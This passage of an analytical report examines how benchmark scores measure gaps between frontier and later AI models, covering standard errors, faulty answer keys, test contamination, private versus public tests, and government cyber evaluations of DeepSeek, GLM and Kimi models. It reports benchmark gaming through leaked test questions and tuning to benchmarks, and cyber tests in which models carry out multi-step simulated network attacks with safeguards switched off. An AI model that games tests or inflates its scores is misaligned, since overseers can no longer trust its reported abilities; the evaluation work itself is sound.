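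The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers defined noise. To stop a few huge tests from dominating the results, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 92% and 93% would then give an index of 0.93, although the difference is 2.7 standard errors when all the questions are counted and is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers sorted the benchmarks into five saturation categories, and only 18% stayed in the same category when they used the full number of questions. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed, so it is more reliable than the claim that about half are saturated.

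A high index also doesn't always mean that a test is nearly solved, because the five best models can cluster at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it.

### Chance differences on small tests

GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, has only 198 of them, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. A model that scores 93% has missed 14 and a model that scores 90% has missed 20. If another 198 questions of the same kind had made up the test, either score could easily have been two points higher or lower. The standard error of a score is

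standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

The standard error is 1.8 points at a score of 93% and 2.1 points at 90%. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is 2.8 points, so a three-point gap is well within chance. At a slope of 0.79, the 95% interval for the compute ratio runs from 0.4 to 25, so the test can't establish which model had more effective compute, let alone how much more. A three-point gap at this level would be statistically significant only on a test with about 660 questions or more.

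Comparing the models question by question can help, since both take the same test. If the stronger model missed 14 questions, the weaker one might miss the same 14 plus six others. Two equally able models would produce a  result this lopsided only about 3% of the time. If the weaker model still missed 20 questions but got one of those 14 right, the figure would rise to 7%.

Epoch AI checked several labs' published GPQA Diamond scores against its own tests of the same models. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, a difference of 1.6 points, which is smaller than the standard error of 2.6 points. When Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page was last updated, in September 2026, the top three models had 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place were 0.75 points apart, or one and a half questions, so two measurements of one model can differ by more than the leading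 models do. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated.

Chance is as likely to widen a gap as to narrow it, but the choice of which models to compare can bias the result. Suppose ten later entrants all have a true ability of 93% on a test of this size. If the errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would average almost 96%. Comparing the leader with the best of many followers therefore tends to understate the gap.

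### Questions with wrong answers

Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach. Suppose two models answer 95% and 98% of sound questions correctly, which implies a compute ratio of 16 at the slope used above. If 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys that neither model matches, the scores become 90.3% and 93.1%. The gap is still nearly three points, but converting these scores without correcting for the faulty questions gives a compute ratio of only 3.

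Coding benchmarks provide the clearest case. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real bug fixes, and a model solves a task if its code passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took the 138 tasks its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. Over a third of the 138 had tests that required details the task never specified, such as the exact function name "get_annotation". Almost a fifth had tests for features the task description left out.

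That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. Models from several labs could then cluster just below 84% even if they used very different amounts of compute.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has since needed repairs too. The original public set had 731 tasks, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The revised set has 642, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) leaves seven of those unscored because their official solutions fail the benchmark's tests.

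Checking every question by hand is slow. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, find suspect questions from the pattern of models' answers. If the answer key is right, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones. If it is wrong, they should match it less often. Land and Bikel apply the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to single questions, with a floor and a variable ceiling added:

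chance of matching the key = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

They fit the curve with the ceiling at 1 and again at 0, and flagged the question if 0 fit better. Using 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, they flagged 874. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. These verdicts came from a strong language model that combined several models' judgements, so a mistake shared by strong models could be counted as an error in the key.

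Questions with wrong answer keys lower the score that a model can get by answering correctly. They also narrow the gap directly, because weaker models give the incorrect answer marked as right more often than stronger ones do.

The method works only when models disagree, so it can't rank questions that all of them get wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models missed. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't include, and another has a garbled correct answer. No clinician has reviewed the list, so some questions may be valid but hard.

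Faulty answer keys don't always cap scores. The benchmark directory labindex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid. If models never matched the keys on those questions, no score could exceed about 92%, but the leading models score above 95%. Either fewer questions are invalid, or models match some of the faulty keys, perhaps by luck or because the keys were in their training data.

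### Test questions in the training data

Contamination tends to raise later models' scores most, because only models trained after a test's publication can learn from its questions. Suppose a leader scores 93% and an entrant with equally good methods would score 85% without contamination, which implies a compute ratio of 12. If the entrant learns leaked answers to 40% of the questions it would have missed, it will score 91%, and the apparent ratio will fall to 2.2.

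In an early attempt to measure this, Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k in 2024, a set of 1,000 new school arithmetic problems designed to match the public GSM8K set in human success rate, number of steps and size of answer. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K questions tended to lose more. Frontier models lost little or nothing, so the public test had understated their lead over the affected models. However, a drop could also mean that the new problems were slightly harder in some way the matching missed, or that models had adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its questions.

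Later studies have used other methods, with mixed results. *Prescriptive Scaling* compares models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with their scores on MATH-500, an older problem set. Training on the competition questions should raise AIME scores only for models released after the competition. Across 90 models, there was a small rise that could have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

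*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives much more direct evidence. Its researchers gave four base models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then reproduced other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer choices and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced less than 1% of GSM8K and 9% of HumanEval. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

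| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last among the four models. The adjustment probably removes some questions that ERNIE could have solved without the leak, but it also misses any question that a model has learned and doesn't recite, so ERNIE's real position remains unknown. The other three models lost far less. Because contamination varies between models, it doesn't justify discounting all later entrants' scores by the same amount.

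The researchers also looked for leaks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. In a separate probe, a music task required a four-part harmony but didn't specify vocal ranges, and K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. On this benchmark, the later model showed more signs of exposure and may have benefited from it.

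OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found signs of contamination in frontier models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on later release notes. Contamination can therefore raise leaders' scores too, and it widens the measured gap if it raises them more than followers' scores.

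Developers can also raise a score without seeing the test, by training on similar tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares seven models with versions tuned for SWE-bench. On three other coding benchmarks, tuning lowered the success rate from 52.4% to 43.1%. Nearly half of the new failures were answers that the scoring software couldn't read because of formatting errors, so underlying ability probably fell by less than the success rate did.

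The MaxxBench benchmark tests for contamination by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the changed tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without an uncontaminated model for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of these large drops came from the changes making the tasks harder. The gap between the two models also shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, so in this case the familiar tasks had exaggerated it.

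Training on test questions sometimes teaches a model something useful. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained one of its French and English models on benchmark questions. The model's scores on those benchmarks reached the level of leading models but did not far exceed it. It also improved on some held-out benchmarks, by as much as 17 points on a medical one. Subtracting every point gained through contamination could therefore underestimate a later entrant's ability.

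### Requiring consistent answers

A stricter scoring rule can reopen a gap that has closed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. Under the strict rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every version correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

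The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict rule they averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, so the spread between them grew from about two points to about twelve.

Repetition magnifies small differences in error rates. Suppose one model fails 2% of the time and another 4%, and each failure is independent. Their chances of getting 16 answers right in a row are

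0.98¹⁶ = 72% and 0.96¹⁶ = 52%

The gap grows from 2 points to 20, although the models and their compute are unchanged. Putting the strict scores into the earlier formula would therefore produce a false increase in the compute ratio.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its failures were independent, its strict score would have been about 70%, but it scored 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families that it gets wrong repeatedly. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text. An entrant trying to close the remaining gap might therefore need better image training more than a larger training run.

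The strict scores also have limits. With only 136 families, each leading model's score has a standard error of about 2 to 3.5 points, so the best model is clearly ahead of the fifth-best, but differences between adjacent models are often unclear. Kelly and colleagues chose only questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly, which makes failures more common than on easy questions in general. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the leading models. The strict score is capped at 100%, so it too will saturate if models keep improving.

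### When a saturated test is enough

Leading models sometimes get similar scores because they have all mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as a sign of real progress when a test is valid and measures a clearly defined ability. If several models can extract the date and total from an invoice with almost no errors, a harder test that separates them may measure something a buyer doesn't need.

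A buyer with a fixed requirement can therefore ignore differences above it. If a job needs 90% accuracy, models with true accuracies of 95% and 98% are both good enough, even if the second took 16 times the compute. A regulator worried about one dangerous capability is in a similar position once two models can both provide it. For both the buyer and the regulator, the relevant quantity is the compute an entrant needs to reach the threshold.

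The threshold has to reflect how people will use the model, though. A company that processes a million invoices will have 50,000 errors to correct at 95% accuracy and 20,000 at 98%, so it may have good reason to pay for the higher accuracy.

Faulty questions and leaked tests matter even to people who can ignore the ceiling on scores. A leaked test could lead a buyer to choose a model that fails at the real task. For a regulator, a faulty test could be worse, because wrong answer keys could keep a dangerous model's score below the threshold.

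## Results on private and harder tests

Evaluators can guard against leaked answers by keeping a test's questions private. On private tests, open-weight models trail closed models (which users can reach only through the developer or its partners) by more months than on public tests. But many private tests are also harder or cover different abilities, so leaked answers may explain only part of the difference.

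### Lags on public and private benchmarks

In 2026 the maintainers of WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, compared open-weight and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. The best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

The maintainers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they recorded when the first closed model reached it and how many months later the first open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to pass certain thresholds on several benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 passed some of the same thresholds when it came out on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models were the first to pass several thresholds on one benchmark, the maintainers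 counted only one crossing. This left about 110 crossings.

Each lag is dated by the open-weight model's release, so the average includes a gap only once an open-weight model has closed it. If open-weight models took three years to match some ability of closed models, that lag would not enter the average until the three years were over.

The crossing dates are reliable only if a benchmark covers all the important models, and few benchmarks do. The maintainers rejected a crossing if an untested model would probably have changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the maintainers overruled some, always to include a crossing it had rejected. Benchmarks also tend to cover more closed models than open-weight ones. This gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early through a lucky score, which lengthens the measured lag.

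Hosting could lengthen the lag on private tests in particular. To keep their questions secret, some evaluators run a Chinese developer's model through another company that promises not to store the data, rather than send the questions to the developer. Bugs in that company's setup can make the model perform slightly worse, and evaluators may not notice.

Some of the private tests are also only partly private. Outside companies may have seen questions from the two ARC-AGI puzzle sets, and OpenAI, which funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, has access to part of it. Such access could help closed models cross thresholds earlier. The results of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro show no sign of this, though it solved too few problems to rule out a modest advantage. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 hardest problems. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over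 two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see.

The public and private groups differ in more than privacy. The public group includes GSM8K and MMLU, which are old and nearly saturated. The three reasoning benchmarks, which had the longest lags, are all private. A single independent evaluator ran every model on only three of the nine public benchmarks, and the other six rely at least partly on scores that developers or users submitted. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of tests can nearly double the lag, but much weaker evidence that privacy is the reason.

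### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem by running its own copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud GPUs. It checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. CAISI (2026) compared the model with American models on nine benchmarks, including two that were held out, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

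| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held out) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
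| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

On six of the seven public benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5, which came out at about the same time. On the held-out ones it was 34 and 33 points behind. But the widest gap, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 difficult security exercises. (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score there from a subset of the exercises.)

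To combine the results, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, in which tasks differ in difficulty but all have the same slope. On the scale that CAISI reports, this amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty) / 400))

If one model leads another by 400 points, its odds of solving any given task are ten times as high, and a lead of 200 points makes them about three times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro had an ability of 800 and GPT-5.5 had 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

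Overall, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, rather than picking ones on which DeepSeek's model did badly.

The gap looks much smaller on public leaderboards. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had measured a gap of 9% in May. The 3% comes from LiveBench, on which the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. These percentages do not contradict CAISI's eight-month lag, because they measure differences in score rather than time.

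### Criticisms of CAISI's tests

A set of benchmarks can be unbalanced even when evaluators commit to it in advance. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects, but it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only one abstract reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, and one cybersecurity benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond. Each could therefore affect the model's estimated overall ability as much as the three mathematics tests combined, and the model did badly on both.

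Two months later, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. The lag may be shorter partly because CAISI dropped its abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, but GLM-5.2 may also be a better model relative to the frontier of its day.

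Outsiders also cannot check results on PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private. In the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter noted that an uncharitable reader could see a US government body declaring American models the best on tests that only it can run. The commenter instead thought that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks, but also suspected that a Chinese evaluator might reach the opposite conclusion, since small choices in how to run an agent can tilt the results.

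This objection is reasonable for PortBench but much weaker for the evaluation as a whole, because the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government, created ARC-AGI-2, and anyone can run the security exercises. The WeirdML maintainers also measured the lag on private benchmarks from several independent organisations and found it was at least as long as CAISI's.

### Cybersecurity tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10, but it measured only cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) bases the current range on two kinds of test.

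The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack step by step. The main network has about 20 machines, and its 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. UK AISI regards these results as weaker evidence than those from narrow tasks because it has fewer networks to test on.

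The table compares these lags with CAISI's and with those in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | – | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, 32-step network | more than 7 months | almost 7 months |
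| CAISI, all subjects | about 8 months | about 6 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag ranges from about two months to eight, depending on the test. Broad indexes do not always give short lags. In November, Epoch AI put the newer GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, within days of its launch. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how severe an outcome each model achieves on 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 reached the most severe level on none of the tasks, while the strongest American models reached it on 20 on average. Given this result, Kimi K3's true success rate at that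 level on similar tasks is probably below about 7%.

On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what ordinary customers can get them to do.

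The full ExploitBench scores also count less severe outcomes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. A gap this wide can reflect a short lag. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 earlier that month, Claude Opus 4.8, which is only seven weeks older than Kimi K3, scored 38% on ExploitBench. The two sets of results may not be strictly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. Still, 38% is far closer to Kimi K3's score than to the leaders' average. Frontier scores had jumped in 2026, which widened the gap in points much more than the lag in time.

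### Kimi K3 in mathematics and web design

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 43 problems, two of which are public. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of Tier 4, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. With 41 private problems, each score has a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points, so the gap of about 50 points is far too large to be due to chance. Kimi K3 also scored below GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, and scaling01 points out that GPT-5.2 Pro was seven months old.

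Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) states that an update in June, shortly before this test, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The leaders now score close to 90% on Tier 4, so few of its remaining problems can have incorrect official answers that no model matches.

At about the same time, Kimi K3 took first place on Code Arena: Frontend, which ranks models by which of their web pages people prefer. It scored 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. The contest has no answer key to memorise, although a developer can still train a model to suit the voters' taste. Kimi K3 therefore does well beyond tests whose answers could have leaked, but not on the hardest mathematics.

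Moonshot's choice of benchmarks made Kimi K3 look stronger overall. The company published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 involved vision or agentic tasks. None covered cybersecurity, and none was a serious test of mathematics. A developer can make a gap look smaller by leaving out the subjects in which its model is weak, even if every published score is accurate.

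### Whether privacy or difficulty widens the gap

Giving the same models two equally difficult sets of questions, one public and one private, would most cleanly isolate the effect of privacy. The GSM1k arithmetic problems came close to providing such a pair, but none of the newer evaluations described here includes one.

CAISI's two software tests come closest to a direct comparison of public and private results. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, to 44% on PortBench, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 81% to 78%. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell from 73% to 41%, almost the same drop as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's drop is therefore weaker evidence of an inflated public score than the comparison with GPT-5.5 alone would suggest. In the later assessment, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87% to 61%.

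The simplest explanation is that PortBench requires abilities that SWE-bench Verified barely tests, and that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at them. American models may also have been trained on public test questions, so contamination could explain part of every drop. But the comparison gives little reason to think that contamination helped DeepSeek's model more than GPT-5.4 mini. The two tests also differ in scoring and token budget, so a model's scores on them are not directly comparable.

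Public tests with wide gaps are more informative, because privacy cannot explain the gap. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench are both public, and the open-weight models were about 40 points behind the leaders on each. In an older evaluation, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro (89.3% against 89.8%) and slightly beat it on one mathematics test, but scored 40.0% against 73.5% on Cybench, a public set of security exercises. A public test can therefore reveal a large gap if it is hard enough, though these results don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject, because the wide gaps were all in cybersecurity.

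Within a single subject, cybersecurity, UK AISI's own tests showed a lag of four or five months on narrow tasks and about seven months or more on the long network attack. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain this difference, since the institute designed both kinds of test for its own evaluations. Length is a more plausible explanation, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps.

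In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to benchmarks in a way that made it generalise less well. He thinks the longer lag on UK AISI's simulated networks suggests that open-weight models can look stronger than they are. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.) His explanation fits the results, but so does the simpler one that Kimi K3 is a somewhat weaker model and hard tests reveal the difference.

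The Decoder suggests a more specific cause. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain little such material. A model trained on it could match Claude in general programming and still be weak at developing exploits.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 was also far behind on FrontierMath, and no such safeguards block mathematics. Open-weight models also aren't always further behind in cybersecurity than in other areas. By CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cybersecurity and about six months behind overall.

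A model that needs many tokens may reach an evaluator's token limit before it finishes a task. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million on a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before, so the limit does not explain the lag of four to five months.

The effect on the long network attack, where the limit was 100 million tokens, is less clear. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which suggests that it met an obstacle rather than worked too slowly. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular cyber skill or the ability to follow a long plan. Kimi K3 completed the attack once within the limit, so it might do so more often with more tokens.

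Giving every model the same number of tokens also favours expensive ones. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model cost as much as one with Opus, so the practical gap for someone with a fixed budget might be smaller than the measured one if the cheaper model succeeds at least occasionally.

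**Weak elicitation.** Evaluators may also fail to bring out a model's full ability. UK AISI believes its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not look for the best way to run each one. CAISI ran its three mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 was only about one point behind GPT-5.5 on each test, so a poor prompt could have created most of an apparent gap. But an effect of that size would explain only a small part of GLM-5.2's 36-point deficit on PortBench.

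Together, these studies suggest that harder and longer tasks are a major cause of the wider gaps. Contamination probably contributes to the difference between public and private tests, but none of them shows how much.

### From capability to compute

These tests measure what models can do, not how much training compute a later developer would need to match them. Estimating that compute from the test results requires further assumptions.

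Under the earlier formula, compute ratio = (G × r)^L, the estimated ratio depends heavily on the choice of test. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and the catch-up rate is 10, a five-month lag, the middle of the range for public tests, corresponds to a compute ratio of about 5. A nine-month lag, the middle of the range for private tests, corresponds to about 19. A forecaster who switched from public to private tests would therefore conclude that the same followers had almost four times less compute relative to the leaders.

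Combining a lag measured on private tests with the usual catch-up rates is also a problem, because researchers have estimated those rates mainly from public benchmarks. If later models' scores on those benchmarks overstate their abilities, the true catch-up rate is lower than 10. At a rate of 5, the nine-month lag corresponds to a ratio of about 11. A consistent estimate would take both the lag and the catch-up rate from held-out tests.

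A gap in points on CAISI's ability scale also cannot be reliably converted into compute without a slope measured on that scale. With the same values of G and r, an eight-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of about 14. Applying the slope of 0.79 from the regression on 809 models to the 460 points between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 gives a ratio of about 2,200, but that slope comes from a single multiple-choice exam and is the wrong one for this purpose.

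CAISI compared running costs on tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more across the seven. But a model that costs less to run did not necessarily take less compute to train.

The compute needed to close a gap also depends on its cause. If Kimi K3 is weak at long cyber tasks because its training included few of them, Moonshot might catch up with a modest amount of reinforcement learning on suitable tasks. If it is weak because its training run was too small, Moonshot would need a much larger run or better methods. A developer could distinguish these causes by training copies of one model on different tasks with the same compute, training other copies on the same tasks with more compute, and comparing them all on held-out tests.

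## What later entrants spent to catch up

The earlier formulas estimate a follower's compute from its lag. Some followers publish enough about their models for a more direct estimate, which helps show how much of their progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

### Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on the model it released in July 2025, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, the run took

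6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K3 came out a year after K2 with 104 billion active parameters, so each training token needed 3.25 times as much compute. Its total training compute also depends on the number of tokens, and Moonshot had not disclosed its training data at launch, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. An intermediate model, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), offers some guidance. Moonshot made it by training K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, which brought the total to about 30.5 trillion tokens and 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

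Moonshot also improved its methods. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on the newer model, reports about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of K2 and attributes the gain to the architecture, training methods and data together. This most naturally means that K2's methods would have needed 2.5 times as much compute to match the results of K3's. The table combines this figure with three possible amounts of training text.

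| Training tokens for K3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to K2 | Effective compute relative to K2 | Share of the increase due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion (as K2) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 times | 8 times | 56% |
| 30.5 trillion (as K2.5) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 times | 16 times | 67% |
| 45 trillion | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 times | 24 times | 71% |

The last column gives shares on a logarithmic scale because the two factors multiply. Extra compute accounts for more than half of the increase in every row, although the split is fairly even in the first row.

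A 2.5-fold gain in a year is close to the historical pre-training rate of about 3 and well below Epoch AI's best guess of 10 for all of training. The comparison with 10 is a little unfair because the K3 report describes post-training separately, so any savings from reinforcement learning or from copying other models' outputs would be additional. Still, the comparison suggests that a strong follower cannot count on a tenfold yearly saving in pre-training, the part of training that uses the most compute.

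K3's compute also has to be compared with the frontier's, which was growing about fivefold a year. Moonshot kept pace with that growth if it trained K3 on about 24 trillion tokens, and its share of the frontier's compute fell if it used fewer. So the K3 launch alone doesn't show whether followers are getting by with a smaller share of the leaders' compute.

Only one part of the efficiency gain has a separate figure. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) report in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that attention residuals make training 1.25 times as efficient, which saves 20% of the compute. Attention residuals let each layer of the network draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. If the gains multiplied, the other changes would together have contributed a factor of 2, but experiments on smaller models have shown that such gains often don't multiply neatly.

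Moonshot treats larger training runs as necessary. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues in the introduction to its K3 report that open-model developers have moved fast on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning but have barely enlarged their base models, most of which still have around a trillion parameters. If that continued, open models would become more alike while the strongest closed models pulled further ahead.

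DeepSeek's V4 Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token, fewer than half as many as K3, so each trillion training tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 6.2 × 10²³ for K3. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V4 Pro on twice as much text as K3 for the same compute. Activating fewer parameters also reduces the compute needed to run the model.

Thezvi attributes many of K3's gains to its size, and thinks it will be a while before Moonshot can make another such jump. He cites Ryan Greenblatt, who puts K3's pre-training about eight months behind the frontier. Thezvi thinks its post-training is closer to the frontier, at least partly because of distillation. That would make sense if post-training is cheaper to copy than pre-training.

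### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a follower apparently needing far less compute. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model.

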